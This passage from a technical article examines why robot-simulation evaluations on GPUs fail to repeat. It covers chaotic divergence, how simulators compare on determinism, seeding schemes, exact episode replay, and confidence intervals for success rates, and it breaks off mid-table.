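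Zhang, Xu and Pan simulated dropping a soft tennis racket onto the ground five times, using the same GPU and byte-identical input files. After the first step, no point on the racket differed by more than 0.02 millimetres between runs. Just before the impact, the centres of mass were still less than 1 millimetre apart. After the impact, the runs separated quickly and the racket ended in visibly different poses. In the final frame, the largest displacement of any point between a pair of runs ranged from 10% to 51% of the racket's size, with a median of 21% across pairs. The largest was 442 millimetres.

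They attribute the divergence mainly to contact, because a tiny difference can determine which edge or corner hits the ground first. However, parts of the racket, mostly the strings, already differed by up to 3% of its size before the impact, more than a thousand times the difference after the first step. The soft strings therefore amplified the error while the racket was in the air, and the impact then caused the large change in pose.

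Zhang, Xu and Pan tested whether the result depended on the kind of error by rotating the racket at the start by angles between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² radians. The final differences were of similar size throughout. This fits a chaotic system in which errors have stopped growing, since a small error is enough to switch the racket from one resting pose to another and a larger one can do no more. However, the smallest rotations may reveal little, because a rotation of 10⁻⁸ radians moves the end of the racket by less than 10 nanometres, while the solver's noise reached 0.02 millimetres in one step. If that noise was still present, only rotations well above 10⁻⁵ radians tested anything new.

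A tennis racket with soft strings is unusually sensitive, so the 300 other scenes that were run twice are a better guide to how often a rounding error changes the outcome. In each, one soft object about a metre in size fell to the ground. The median difference between the two runs in the final frame was only 1 millimetre.

| Difference between two runs | Average over the whole motion | Final frame |
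|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of the object's size | 35 scenes (11.7%) | 71 scenes (23.7%) |
| More than 5% | 3 scenes (1.0%) | 23 scenes (7.7%) |
| More than 10% | 2 scenes (0.7%) | 4 scenes (1.3%) |

The largest final difference was 35% of the object's size. In the scenes that diverged, the two runs differed by less than a millimetre until the object touched the ground. Thin, branching and non-convex shapes were more likely to diverge. Each recording lasted just over a second, and the fall took about half of that, so some differences might have grown further in a longer run.

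One of the objects, a soft key, fell in different directions in its two runs. A network that Zhang, Xu and Pan had trained to give a single prediction put the key between the two, in a pose that neither run produced. When a rounding error determines which of two poses an object comes to rest in, the average of the two can be a pose that never occurs. Zhang, Xu and Pan also trained a diffusion model, which can generate several possible motions from the same start. In each of its eight predictions, the key fell to one side or the other, and the closest prediction came near the simulated poses.

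The experiment shows that contact can amplify solver noise by a factor of thousands within about half a second. These figures don't apply directly to a robot arm handling rigid bowls, because the experiment used soft bodies, which have many more ways to move, and had no policy that could correct or worsen an error.

### Sixteen copies of the same collision

Training software often simulates many copies of a scene in parallel on one GPU, and the copies may not agree with one another. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulators for agreement between copies and between runs. In the simulated scene, a 178-gram steel ball rolls down a 20-degree wooden slope and hits a 3 × 3 × 3 stack of wooden cubes, each weighing 5 grams and with edges 2 centimetres long. The program records the cubes' positions after 5 seconds.

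Each run contained 16 identical copies of the scene, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues carried out ten runs per simulator. They fixed the seeds and switched off all deliberate randomization. To compare two copies, they used the earth mover's distance. This pairs every cube in one copy with a different cube in the other, choosing the pairs so that the average distance is as small as possible:

*W*(*e*, *e*′) = min over all pairings π of (1/27) · Σ ‖*x*ₑ,ᵢ − *x*ₑ′,π(ᵢ)‖

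Here *x*ₑ,ᵢ is the horizontal position of cube *i* in copy *e*, so the distance does not include height. If two copies differ only because two cubes have swapped places, the distance between them is zero, because the measure compares the pattern of cubes, not the path of each one.

Parallel variability is this distance averaged over all 120 pairs of copies in one run. For run-to-run variability, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues pooled the 432 cube positions from all 16 copies in each run and compared the pooled patterns for 45 pairs of runs. They also built the slope and cubes in a laboratory, carried out 16 trials, and measured how far each simulator's pooled pattern lay from the real one. Values in the table are in centimetres, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

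| Type | Simulator | Parallel variability | Run-to-run variability | Distance from the real cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isaac Lab | 4.21 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 5.40 ± 0.00 |
| 1 | ManiSkill | 4.76 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.52 ± 0.00 |
| 2 | Genesis | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 4.78 ± 0.00 |
| 2 | MJX | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 3.97 ± 0.00 |
| 3 | Madrona | 32.53 ± 1.86 | 11.47 ± 1.40 | 211.60 ± 2.22 |
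| 3 | MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 ± 1.39 | 2.15 ± 0.82 | 4.23 ± 0.74 |
| 4 | MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.39 ± 0.47 | 3.38 ± 0.11 |

The four types differ in whether results varied between copies in the same run, between runs, both, or neither. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, results varied between copies but not between runs. Genesis and MJX showed no variation of either kind, while Madrona and MuJoCo Warp showed both. In MuJoCo Playground, a collection of robot-learning tasks for MuJoCo, all 16 copies matched in every run, but the result changed from one run to the next.

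In Isaac Lab, ManiSkill and MuJoCo Warp, a cube in one copy lay on average more than two cube widths from the same cube in another. Madrona's figures are much higher because its cubes had too little friction to slow down properly and slid far beyond the real ones. Differences below 0.05 millimetres are rounded to 0.00, so a value of 0.00 does not establish bitwise determinism.

The two variability columns are not directly comparable, because pooling can hide differences. If copy 3 and copy 9 swapped results between runs, the pooled pattern would stay the same and the run-to-run distance would be zero. Even if every copy ended differently each time, two pools of 432 cubes would tend to resemble each other more than two sets of 27. MuJoCo Warp's 2.15 centimetres may therefore understate how much an individual copy changes. Pooling makes no difference for MuJoCo Playground, because all 16 copies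 in a run have the same pattern.

A repeatable simulation is not necessarily realistic. ManiSkill came closest to matching the real cubes, although its copies varied more than Isaac Lab's. The comparison also puts Genesis and MJX at a disadvantage, because their 16 copies were identical and could not reproduce any scatter among the 16 real trials.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues recommend MJX and Genesis for fair comparisons and repeated runs. How the speed of these two compares with Isaac Lab's depends on the scene. The team measured simulation steps per second with each simulator running as many copies of the scene as it could. With falling cubes, Isaac Lab reached about 472,000, Genesis 22,000 and MJX 5,300. With a robot arm making random movements, Genesis was the fastest of all at 11.1 million, while MJX and Isaac Lab each reached about 1.9 million. The simulators differ in many other ways,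 so these figures do not isolate the effect of repeatability on speed, but they show that a repeatable simulator can be fast.

### Why copies can differ when runs do not

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation between parallel copies of a simulation to changes in the order in which GPU threads add numbers. For Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, which both use PhysX, they point to differences in execution order on the GPU. But random thread timing should also make results vary from one run to the next. Isaac Lab's copies differed by an average of 4.21 centimetres in every run, with a standard deviation of 0.00, and the pooled patterns matched across all ten runs. Random timing would be very unlikely to produce this result. It seems a much better explanation for MuJoCo Warp, where results differ between copies and between runs, and the amount of variation also changes.

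A more likely cause in Isaac Lab and ManiSkill is something that differs between copies but stays the same in every run, possibly each copy's position in the simulated world. PhysX-based simulators usually lay the copies out in a grid, so the same cube has different coordinates in each copy, and computers store large coordinates less precisely than small ones. Near 0.08 metres, where the stack of cubes stands in the original scene, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 7 nanometres apart. In a copy 10 metres further along, the gap is almost 1 micrometre. The two copies therefore start with different rounding errors, and these errors are the same in every run.

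NVIDIA's documentation supports this explanation. According to Isaac Lab's *Known Issues*, identical actions from identical initial states can lead to different results because some environments are further from the world's origin than others. The page suggests placing all environments at the origin and turning off collisions between them, which may reduce performance by around 15–50%.

Users of Isaac Gym, the earlier NVIDIA simulator, observed the same pattern. *Different results based on environment spacing*, by aart.stuurman, describes two environments that behaved differently until the spacing between them was set to zero. With wide spacing, robots drifted on a flat plane even with their motors off, and the drift changed with their position in the grid. The developers confirmed in a reply that PhysX used 32-bit numbers in Isaac Gym.

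klinzw, in *Individual envs are not deterministic?*, found that environments disagreed with one another although results were mostly consistent from session to session. The environments also disagreed when the simulation ran on the CPU, so the GPU's thread timing cannot be the whole explanation. The developer who replied found that two environments matched at zero spacing. With 36 environments, however, the results did not always match, even though all of them stood in the same place.

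Position in the world is therefore not the only cause, and a copy's place in the batch may be another. According to NVIDIA, PhysX on a GPU merges the entire scene into a single island, which would include all the copies. The contacts of copy 1 and copy 12 may then have different places in the calculation, the same ones in every run, and so different rounding errors. PhysX's enhanced determinism setting, according to *Sims are no longer deterministic when multi-threading is enabled and rigidbodies overlap*, switches off some batching optimizations that can cause such differences.

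An experiment could separate the two causes by first moving all 16 copies to the origin without changing their order in the batch, then changing the order while keeping them at the origin. Until someone does this for the ball and cubes, a fixed cause is well supported, but exactly what it is remains uncertain. Repeated runs may also differ. klinzw later reported that a bowl shaking in a robot's grasp flew out at different angles in different sessions, although the bowl's position, the grasp and the arm's movement were fixed. This conflicts with Isaac Lab's promise of identical runs for rigid bodies on the same hardware and version, unless some unnoticed part of klinzw's program changed.

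In MuJoCo Playground, by contrast, all 16 copies agree within a run, but results differ between runs. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues suggest that small errors send the iterative solver along different paths in different runs. This doesn't explain why all the copies in a run would take the same path. A choice the software makes once at startup, such as which GPU kernel to use, would fit better, but they did not test this, so it remains a guess.

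All the *GPUSimBench* results come from one computer with a single RTX 5070 GPU and particular software versions. The variability figures come from a single scene in which a ball scatters a stack of cubes. The scene involves many contacts but has no policy to correct errors and no success check. Other hardware, or a task such as a robot placing one bowl, could give a different ranking.

### From centimetres to changed outcomes

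A difference in position changes an episode's score only if it moves the object across the limit in the success check. Suppose a script accepts a bowl that lands less than 5 centimetres to the left or right of a plate's centre, and landing positions are normally distributed around the centre with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The policy then succeeds in about 90% of episodes. If every bowl lands 1 millimetre further to the right in a second run, the outcome changes in about 0.7% of episodes. With a shift of 1 centimetre, it changes in about 7%.

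If the two runs use the same machine and conditions, they are equally likely to succeed, so about as many episodes should change from success to failure as from failure to success. These changes partly cancel out, so the overall success rate changes by less than the fraction of episodes affected, but the changes that don't cancel still add to its uncertainty.

When chaos has amplified a rounding error as far as the scene allows, a second run from the same initial state resembles a new random attempt. If the policy succeeds from that state with probability *p*, the two outcomes differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% for *p* = 0.9 and 50% for *p* = 0.5.

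A benchmark's average score does not determine these probabilities. A policy that scores 90% over 50 initial states might have a 90% chance of success from each one, in which case an average of nine episodes will change outcome between two runs. It might instead always succeed from 45 states and always fail from the other five, so that no outcomes change even if the objects follow a different path each time. Only repeated runs from the same initial states can distinguish the two cases. Neither the cross-hardware traces nor the racket and cube experiments included enough repeated episodes with a policy to estimate how common each case is.

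## What does seeding control, and how is an episode replayed exactly?

To find out whether an episode would end the same way twice, an engineer has to start it twice from the same initial state, usually by setting a seed. A seed fixes the sequence of numbers that a random number generator produces, but not how the program uses them. Two versions of a program with the same seed can therefore put an object, such as a bowl, in different places.

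### What one extra random draw changes

Many simulations draw all their random numbers in turn from one generator. Suppose a developer adds random camera brightness to the bowl task and keeps the seed. The first five numbers stay the same, but most of them now serve a different purpose:

| Number drawn | Original program | Program with random brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | bowl, left to right | bowl, left to right |
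| 0.84 | bowl, front to back | camera brightness |
| 0.47 | plate, left to right | bowl, front to back |
| 0.66 | plate, front to back | plate, left to right |
| 0.09 | bowl in episode 2 | plate, front to back |

The developer changed only the camera, but the bowl and the plate also start in new positions. If the success rate falls from 84% to 80%, the new positions may have caused the drop.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) analyses this problem in simulated epidemics. One example compares an epidemic without vaccination to one in which some people receive a vaccine that has no effect. The two epidemics should be identical. But the program draws a number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine protects them, and these draws shift all the later ones, so other random events turn out differently. Each version still gives correct averages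 over many seeds, but comparing two runs that share a seed is no longer valid.

The number of random draws can also change without any edit to the program. Scene code often places an object by trying random positions until it finds a free one, so it draws more numbers for a crowded table than for an empty one.

When simulations run in parallel, an episode's starting state can also depend on the policy being tested and on how many copies run at once. Suppose two copies of the bowl task share a random number generator, and each new episode uses the next number to set the bowl's position. The first two numbers go to the two copies, and the third goes to whichever copy finishes first. A faster policy can change which copy finishes first, and therefore which starting positions each copy gets.

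Isaac Lab sets one seed for several libraries, including PyTorch and NumPy, when it constructs the environment. This is a sensible minimum because it also covers library code that draws from a global generator. However, all code that draws from the same global generator shares one sequence of random numbers.

### A generator for each purpose and episode

A sturdier scheme creates a separate generator for each kind of randomness and starts it afresh in every episode. NumPy's *Parallel random number generation* shows how to derive a generator from a list that contains a root seed and an identifier for each worker process. The same method works with an episode number and a purpose:

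```python
PURPOSES = {"scene": 0, "physics": 1, "sensor": 2, "policy": 3}

def make_generators(root_seed, episode):
    return {name: default_rng([code, episode, root_seed])
            for name, code in PURPOSES.items()}

for episode in episodes_to_run:
    rng = make_generators(root_seed, episode)
    scene = place_objects(rng["scene"])
    set_friction_and_mass(scene, rng["physics"])
    while not finished(scene):
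        image = add_noise(render(scene), rng["sensor"])
        action = policy(image, rng["policy"])
        step(scene, action)
```

An engineer can now run episode 37 alone and get the same bowl position as in the full evaluation, however many copies run in parallel. Adding camera noise no longer changes the bowl's position either.

The list is safer than adding the episode number to the seed. If they are added, episode 1 of an evaluation with seed 100 uses the same generator as episode 0 of an evaluation with seed 101, so two supposedly independent evaluations share nearly all their starting positions. Each purpose has a fixed code number because Python's built-in hash of a string changes by default each time the program starts.

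ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* describes a similar arrangement, with one generator for each parallel environment. Users can pass a list with a seed for every environment. If they pass a single integer, the first environment uses it and the others use seeds derived from it. By default, ManiSkill restarts these generators only when the user passes a seed, but the enhanced determinism option restarts them at every reset. Unlike the PhysX setting of the same name, this option controls random numbers.

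Even when each purpose has its own generator, an extra draw can change later draws for the same purpose. If the scene code adds a cup before it places the bowl, the bowl's position still changes. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) goes further and gives every kind of random decision its own generator. The program seeds each generator with the user's seed plus a number derived from the decision's name.

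Buffalo and colleagues argue that even this can be too coarse, because many draws still share each generator. They recommend counter-based generators, which keep no position in a sequence and compute each random number directly from the seed and a label. For example, the camera noise at step 57 of episode 12 would be a function of the seed and the label "camera, episode 12, step 57", so no earlier draw could affect it. The label has to include the step, or the camera would receive the same noise throughout the episode.

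The developer still has to decide what counts as the same random event. If a mug replaces the bowl, labelling the random draw "first object" gives the mug the bowl's old position, whereas labelling it "mug" gives the mug a new one. Buffalo and colleagues regard this choice as a modelling decision that software cannot make automatically.

### Checking whether an episode repeats

Good seeding makes a repeat possible, but only a test can establish that it happens. The test has six steps:

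1. Pin the versions and the hardware. Fix the releases of the simulator, physics engine, neural-network library and graphics driver, and use the same CPU and GPU models.
2. Set the deterministic options in the physics engine and the network library. Keep the time step constant, and set friction and other physical parameters before the first step.
3. Seed each generator and write down the root seed.
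4. Run the same episode twice, each time in a fresh process.
5. Compute a hash of the state, the image and the action at every step, and compare the two lists.
6. Find the first hash that differs, then rerun the pair and save the full data around that step.

Jiang and colleagues compared runs step by step in this way to trace differences between computers. A hash shows only whether two pieces of data are identical, so they also measured how much the runs differed. They used the largest difference in any single number for states and actions, and the average pixel difference for images.

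The first difference narrows down the cause:

| What differs first | What still matches | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| State after the reset | seed and program | a generator without a seed |
| Image | state | renderer, graphics driver or sensor noise |
| Action | image and instruction | the policy's arithmetic or its random samples |
| State after a step | previous state and action | the physics engine, or internal values that the recorded state leaves out |

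In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that LIBERO, running on robosuite 1.4.0, places fixtures using an unseeded random number generator. As a result, two runs with the same seed can have different scenes.

Engineers can confirm a suspected source of nondeterminism by testing that component alone. They can give the policy the same recorded images twice and compare the actions, or give the simulator the same recorded actions twice and compare the states. Any difference must come from the component being tested, because the other one is not running.

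Total reward is a poor substitute for hashes. In *"Rewards" in repetitive tests are clearly different*, DDPG7 describes testing a trained policy for a six-axis robot in Isaac Gym. After DDPG7 switched on PyTorch's deterministic option, the total reward mostly alternated between 137,862,304 and 137,861,968, which seemed close enough, but comparing hashes would have flagged the difference immediately. The problem later returned with the option still on and the seed set to 42. Rewards ranged from 169 million to 926 million on the simulator's GPU pipeline, while on the CPU pipeline the reward was 173,245,376 in every episode after the first. Setting the seed and using PyTorch's deterministic option were therefore not enough to make the GPU results repeatable.

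One matching pair of runs is weak evidence that a whole evaluation is reproducible. Because PhysX recycles internal data between episodes, an engineer should also compare episode 37 run alone with episode 37 run after the previous 36. Buffalo and colleagues suggest testing the random number generators with a version of the ineffective vaccine. For a robot, the program would draw one extra random number and discard it. If the bowl's position changes, two parts of the program share a generator. If nothing changes, other draws may still share one.

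### What to record

Another laboratory can repeat the test only if it knows what was run. Jiang and colleagues list much of the information shown in the table. Replaying an episode exactly requires the information in the last row.

| Level | What to record |
|---|---|
| Policy | checkpoint (the saved network weights), input scaling, and the code that converts outputs into robot commands |
| Benchmark | code revision, full command and configuration, time limit, success check |
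| Software | versions of the simulator, physics engine, PyTorch, CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU software) and graphics driver |
| Hardware | CPU and GPU models, number of parallel environments |
| Randomness | root seed, how each generator derives from it, and any seeds the evaluation skipped |
| Each episode | seed, initial state, instruction, outcome, number of steps |
| Each physics step | joint commands and forces, and any values the benchmark's code changes |

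Storing the outcome of each episode takes little space and allows checks that an average does not. Zhou and colleagues ran one policy twice on 40 RoboTwin tasks, and the two runs shared 675 seeds. The outcome differed between the two runs on 46 of those seeds (6.8%), which could not be calculated from the two averages alone.

### Replaying an episode exactly

To see what happened in a particular failure, an engineer has to replay the episode without the policy, because running the policy again may produce a different episode. SimuGuard, which Zhou and colleagues built to look for failures caused by faulty contact physics, depends on exact replay.

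SimuGuard attaches to the benchmark's evaluation script and records the inputs to every physics step. For PhysX, these are the target positions and velocities of the robot's joints and the forces on them. For MuJoCo, they are the control inputs, the applied forces and the poses of any bodies the program moves directly. Each policy action covers tens of physics steps, so this record is much finer than a list of actions.

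To replay an episode, SimuGuard starts a fresh process, rebuilds the scene from its seed and applies the recorded inputs from the first step, so the simulator recomputes the whole motion. Replay also required three other details.

The first concerns the solver's starting guess (MuJoCo's warm start). The version of robosuite that LIBERO uses overwrites this guess when it recalculates the dynamics before each step. SimuGuard records the overwritten values and restores them at the same point in the replay. It also restores LIBERO's fixtures to their recorded positions, because the seed does not determine them.

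Benchmark code may also change the scene between physics steps. For example, the code for one of RoboCasa's kitchen fixtures sets the position of the fixture's door joint. A replay that contains only the robot's commands would omit such changes.

Finally, a success check may read values outside the physical state. RoboTwin checks how far the program commanded the gripper to open, which can differ from how far it is open. When SimuGuard restored this command, all 12 failed episodes from a bowl-stacking task had the same outcome on replay, compared with only seven when it did not.

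Zhou and colleagues counted a replay as exact if every recorded number for every tracked object matched:

| Test | Benchmark | Exact replays |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes in a fresh process | RoboTwin | 96 of 96 |
| Episodes on another machine | RoboTwin | 25 of 25 |
| Complete episodes | LIBERO | 400 of 400 |
| Episodes without the recorded warm start | LIBERO | 0 of 33 |
| Episodes in a rebuilt scene | RoboDojo, which uses Isaac Sim | 13 of 13 |

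In the LIBERO rows, no replay was exact without the warm start. Zhou and colleagues also report that three replays of a RoboTwin cabinet task diverged from the recordings, and they left those replays out of their counts. Replay succeeded on another machine, but it may not succeed on every computer. In Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO comparison, a different CPU changed the physical state after the first step.

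Exact replay lets engineers test explanations for a failure. They can replay an episode up to a tenth of a second before a bowl falls, change one physical parameter and see whether the bowl still falls. Everything before the change is identical, so the parameter must have caused any new outcome. But the robot keeps making its recorded movements after the change, even if the policy would have responded differently to the new situation.

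### Why a saved PhysX state does not resume exactly

Replaying from the beginning is slow if the interesting moment comes near the end. Loading a state saved just before that moment would be quicker, but PhysX does not save the contact information it keeps between steps.

After loading, the bowl and the gripper are in the right places with the right velocities, but the engine must work out their contacts without the earlier information, so it may find slightly different contact points and compute different forces. Zhou and colleagues found that trajectories restored during contact diverged by millimetres to centimetres in SAPIEN, the simulator behind RoboTwin. In Isaac Sim they were 0.2 to 1 millimetre apart after 500 steps.

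Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of this stored information directly. In some RoboTwin episodes, a physics error throws a can out of a basket. Just before the error, they overwrote the can's position with exactly the same position. This only cleared the remembered contacts, yet the error disappeared in six of nine episodes.

Saved states are still useful at the start of an episode. If both runs load the state into a newly built scene, neither has contact data left over from earlier steps. ManiSkill advises users to recreate the objects from the seed and then load the saved state, which contains positions, velocities and joint angles. The saved state leaves out textures, the positions of fixed cameras and the stiffness of the robot's controller, so it cannot replace the seed.

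### What repeatability costs

Some of these measures slow evaluation down. ManiSkill warns that drawing random numbers from a separate generator for each environment is slower than drawing them for all environments in one call, but gives no figure. It recommends using separate generators at least for loading objects and textures, which happens rarely during training.

Zhou and colleagues found that recording with SimuGuard added 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds to every physics step in SAPIEN. The 96 failed RoboTwin episodes averaged about 25,000 steps, so recording one of them adds roughly three to five minutes. Recording increased the running time by 23% in LIBERO and took up 3–7% of the running time in Isaac Sim. A recording of one of the RoboTwin episodes needs only about 2 to 3 megabytes of storage. Recording did not alter the simulation, since the tracked objects moved identically with SimuGuard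 on and off.

### A repeatable score from a favourable seed

Even if an episode replays bit for bit, a fixed seed gives only one sample of the policy's behavior. Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video together with its actions, three times on a RoboTwin task in which the robot puts a can in a basket. Each run had 30 scored episodes, and the policy succeeded in 23, 24 and 20 of them. Of the 37 seeds used across the runs, 15 led to success in some runs and failure in others.

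RoboTwin's seed fixes the scene, but the policy samples new actions on each run. If the laboratory had also fixed the seed of the policy's random number generator and eliminated numerical differences between runs, every rerun would have produced the same score, whether that was 80% or 67%.

This makes it easy to choose a seed that gives an unusually high score, deliberately or not. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of episodes on average, and a researcher evaluates it with ten root seeds, using 50 new episodes for each. The best of the ten scores will be about 88% on average. If the researcher publishes only that score and its seed, anyone who reruns the evaluation on a deterministic system will get the same inflated score.

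Choosing the best checkpoint has a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues trained a small policy on LIBERO and tested several checkpoints on the benchmark itself. The best checkpoints averaged 97.6% over four suites, compared with 95.1% for the final ones. Some of that gain may be real because different checkpoints are different policies, but any gain from picking the best evaluation seed is luck, since every seed tests the same policy.

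A benchmark can also select seeds automatically. Before testing a policy on a seed, RoboTwin runs a scripted demonstration and skips the seed if the demonstration fails. This excludes scenes that may be impossible, but in Zhou and colleagues' evaluation of LingBot-VA, it skipped 968 seeds and left 2,060 scored episodes. On one cabinet task, RoboTwin skipped 272 seeds to obtain 40 scored episodes. The success rate therefore covers only scenes that the script can solve, which may be easier than the rest. The demonstration can also pass on a seed in one run and fail in another, so two laboratories may test different scenes.

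Researchers can prevent most of this by choosing the seeds before they see any results and reporting what happened with every seed, including any they skipped. A benchmark can remove the choice by giving everyone the same starting positions, as LIBERO does, but developers can then tune their policies to those positions.

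## How many episodes does a success rate need?

Choosing seeds in advance prevents a researcher from picking a favourable score, but the score's precision still depends on the number of episodes and on whether they are independent.

### The standard error

Suppose a policy succeeds in each episode with probability *p*, independently of the others. The outcome *Y* is 1 or 0, so *Y*² equals *Y*, and the variance of one outcome is

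Var(*Y*) = E[*Y*²] − E[*Y*]² = *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent episodes add up, so the number of successes in *n* episodes has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The success rate is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured success rate and the true one:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

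If a policy's true success rate is 90%, the rate measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Halving that takes 400 episodes, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes.

With many episodes, the measured rate is roughly normally distributed, and about 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The simplest 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is therefore the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a policy that succeeds about 90% of the time, a margin of ±5 percentage points takes about 140 episodes, ±2 points about 860, and ±1 point about 3,500. At a success rate near 50%, the same margins take about 380, 2,400 and 9,600 episodes.

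The Wald interval works badly for small samples. If a policy succeeds in nine episodes out of ten, the interval is 90% ± 19 points, which extends to an impossible 109%. If it succeeds in all ten, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, although ten successes don't prove that the policy never fails. This problem is most serious in safety tests, where engineers hope to see no failures.

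### The Wilson interval

The trouble comes from estimating the standard error with the measured rate *p̂*, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate value of *p* would imply. It contains every *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

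[ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval stays between 0% and 100%. Its midpoint is the success rate after adding about two successes and two failures to the data, so it lies closer to 50% than the measured rate. For nine successes in ten episodes, the midpoint is 79%.

| Episodes | Measured 50% | Measured 90% | Measured 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
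| 10 | 23.7–76.3% | 59.6–98.2% | 65.5–99.5% |
| 50 | 36.6–63.4% | 78.6–95.7% | 85.1–98.4% |
| 100 | 40.4–59.6% | 82.6–94.5% | 88.8–97.8% |
| 500 | 45.6–54.4% | 87.1–92.3% | 92.7–96.6% |
| 2,000 | 47.8–52.2% | 88.6–91.2% | 94.0–95.9% |

Ten or 50 episodes cannot produce exactly 95%, so those two entries only show what the formula gives between neighbouring whole numbers of successes.

### Ten episodes per task

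Many benchmarks cover a lot of tasks but run few episodes on each. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks built on Isaac Lab and tested five policies with ten episodes per task. It puts the 95% margin for a single task at about ±30 points near a success rate of 50% and ±19 points near 90%, and advises readers to treat these per-task success rates as coarse indicators. With 100 episodes per task, the margins fall to about ±10 and ±6 points.

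The total is much more precise. The best policy, π₀.₅, succeeded in 28.0% of its 1,200 episodes, which gives a Wilson interval of 25.5–30.6%. Scores for groups of tasks are between the two in precision. For example, π₀.₅ succeeded in 18 of 60 episodes (30%) on the six tasks that test whether a policy can recognize objects by size, which gives an interval of 20–43%.

Yang and colleagues recommend at least 100 episodes per task for drawing conclusions about a single task or for resolving differences of less than 10 percentage points between policies. One hundred may be too few to resolve such differences, because the difference between two independent scores has a larger margin of error than either score alone, by a factor of √2 if the two margins are equal. With 100 episodes per policy and success rates near 50%, the margin for the difference is about ±14 points. Testing both policies on the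 same initial states can reduce this margin.

### The Bayesian alternative

If many laboratories each ran the test and computed a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true success rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in one particular interval. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes which success rates seemed plausible before the test.

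For successes and failures, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) · (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). The probability of *k* successes in *n* episodes is proportional to *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, the posterior:

Beta(*a*, *b*) before the test → Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) after it

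With *a* = *b* = 1, every success rate is equally plausible at the start. After nine successes in ten episodes, the posterior is Beta(10, 2). Its mean is 83%, and the middle 95% of its probability lies between 58.7% and 97.7%, close to the Wilson interval of 59.6–98.2%. Unlike a confidence interval, the posterior also gives the probability that the policy's true success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, which is 68% for a threshold of 80%.

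The prior matters when data are scarce. If an earlier version succeeded in eight of ten episodes, a researcher who gives that result full weight might start from Beta(8, 2) and would end with a posterior mean of 85%. Two laboratories with the same ten episodes can therefore publish different estimates, which is a reason to report the raw counts too. With 450 successes in 500 episodes, the uniform prior and the Wilson formula give intervals that agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

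Both methods treat 500 episodes as 500 independent pieces of evidence, even if many of them started from the same state.

### Splitting the variance between states and repeats

Suppose a researcher draws *m* initial states at random and runs the policy *r* times from each. From state *i*, the policy succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, which might be 0.99 when a bowl starts near the middle of the table and 0.4 when it starts at the edge of the arm's reach. The probability reflects everything that can still vary once the state is fixed, including the policy's random action samples and numerical non-determinism.

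The average outcome over the *r* repeats from one state varies for two reasons. The state itself may be easy or hard, which contributes Var(*p*ᵢ). The repeats also scatter around *p*ᵢ, with variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*r*. The law of total variance allows us to add the first term to the average of the second. Averaging over *m* independent states then divides everything by *m*:

Var(score) = Var(*p*ᵢ)/*m* + E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/(*mr*)

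More repeats shrink only the second term, whereas more states shrink both.

With one episode per state, *r* = 1. Let *p* be the average of *p*ᵢ over all possible states. Since Var(*p*ᵢ) = E[*p*ᵢ²] − *p*² and E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] = *p* − E[*p*ᵢ²], the E[*p*ᵢ²] terms cancel:

Var(score) = (E[*p*ᵢ²] − *p*² + *p* − E[*p*ᵢ²])/*m* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*

This is the ordinary binomial variance, and it does not depend on how much of the variation comes from numerical non-determinism. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of episodes on average, and an evaluation runs it once from each of 500 random states. If the simulator and policy are fully deterministic, every *p*ᵢ is 0 or 1, and a rerun on the same states gives the same score. If rounding errors and contact make every state equally uncertain, every *p*ᵢ is 0.8, about 32% of the outcomes change in a rerun, and the difference between the two scores has a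 standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard error of a single run is 1.8 points in both cases, so numerical non-determinism makes the score less repeatable without making the estimate of *p* less precise.

This holds only if non-determinism leaves the average success rate unchanged and the episodes remain independent. Episodes could lose their independence if a library picks a different GPU kernel at each launch, because the choice affects every episode in the run. Suppose these choices change the policy's true success rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. A score of 90% over 2,000 episodes then has a standard error of about 2.1 points instead of 0.7, and adding episodes to the same run will never bring it below 2. A researcher can detect this variation only by launching the whole evaluation several times.

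### When repeats help

The value of repeats depends on how much *p*ᵢ varies. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for three invented policies, all with an average success rate of 80%.

| Success probability across states | 50 states, once each | 50 states, ten times each | 500 states, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
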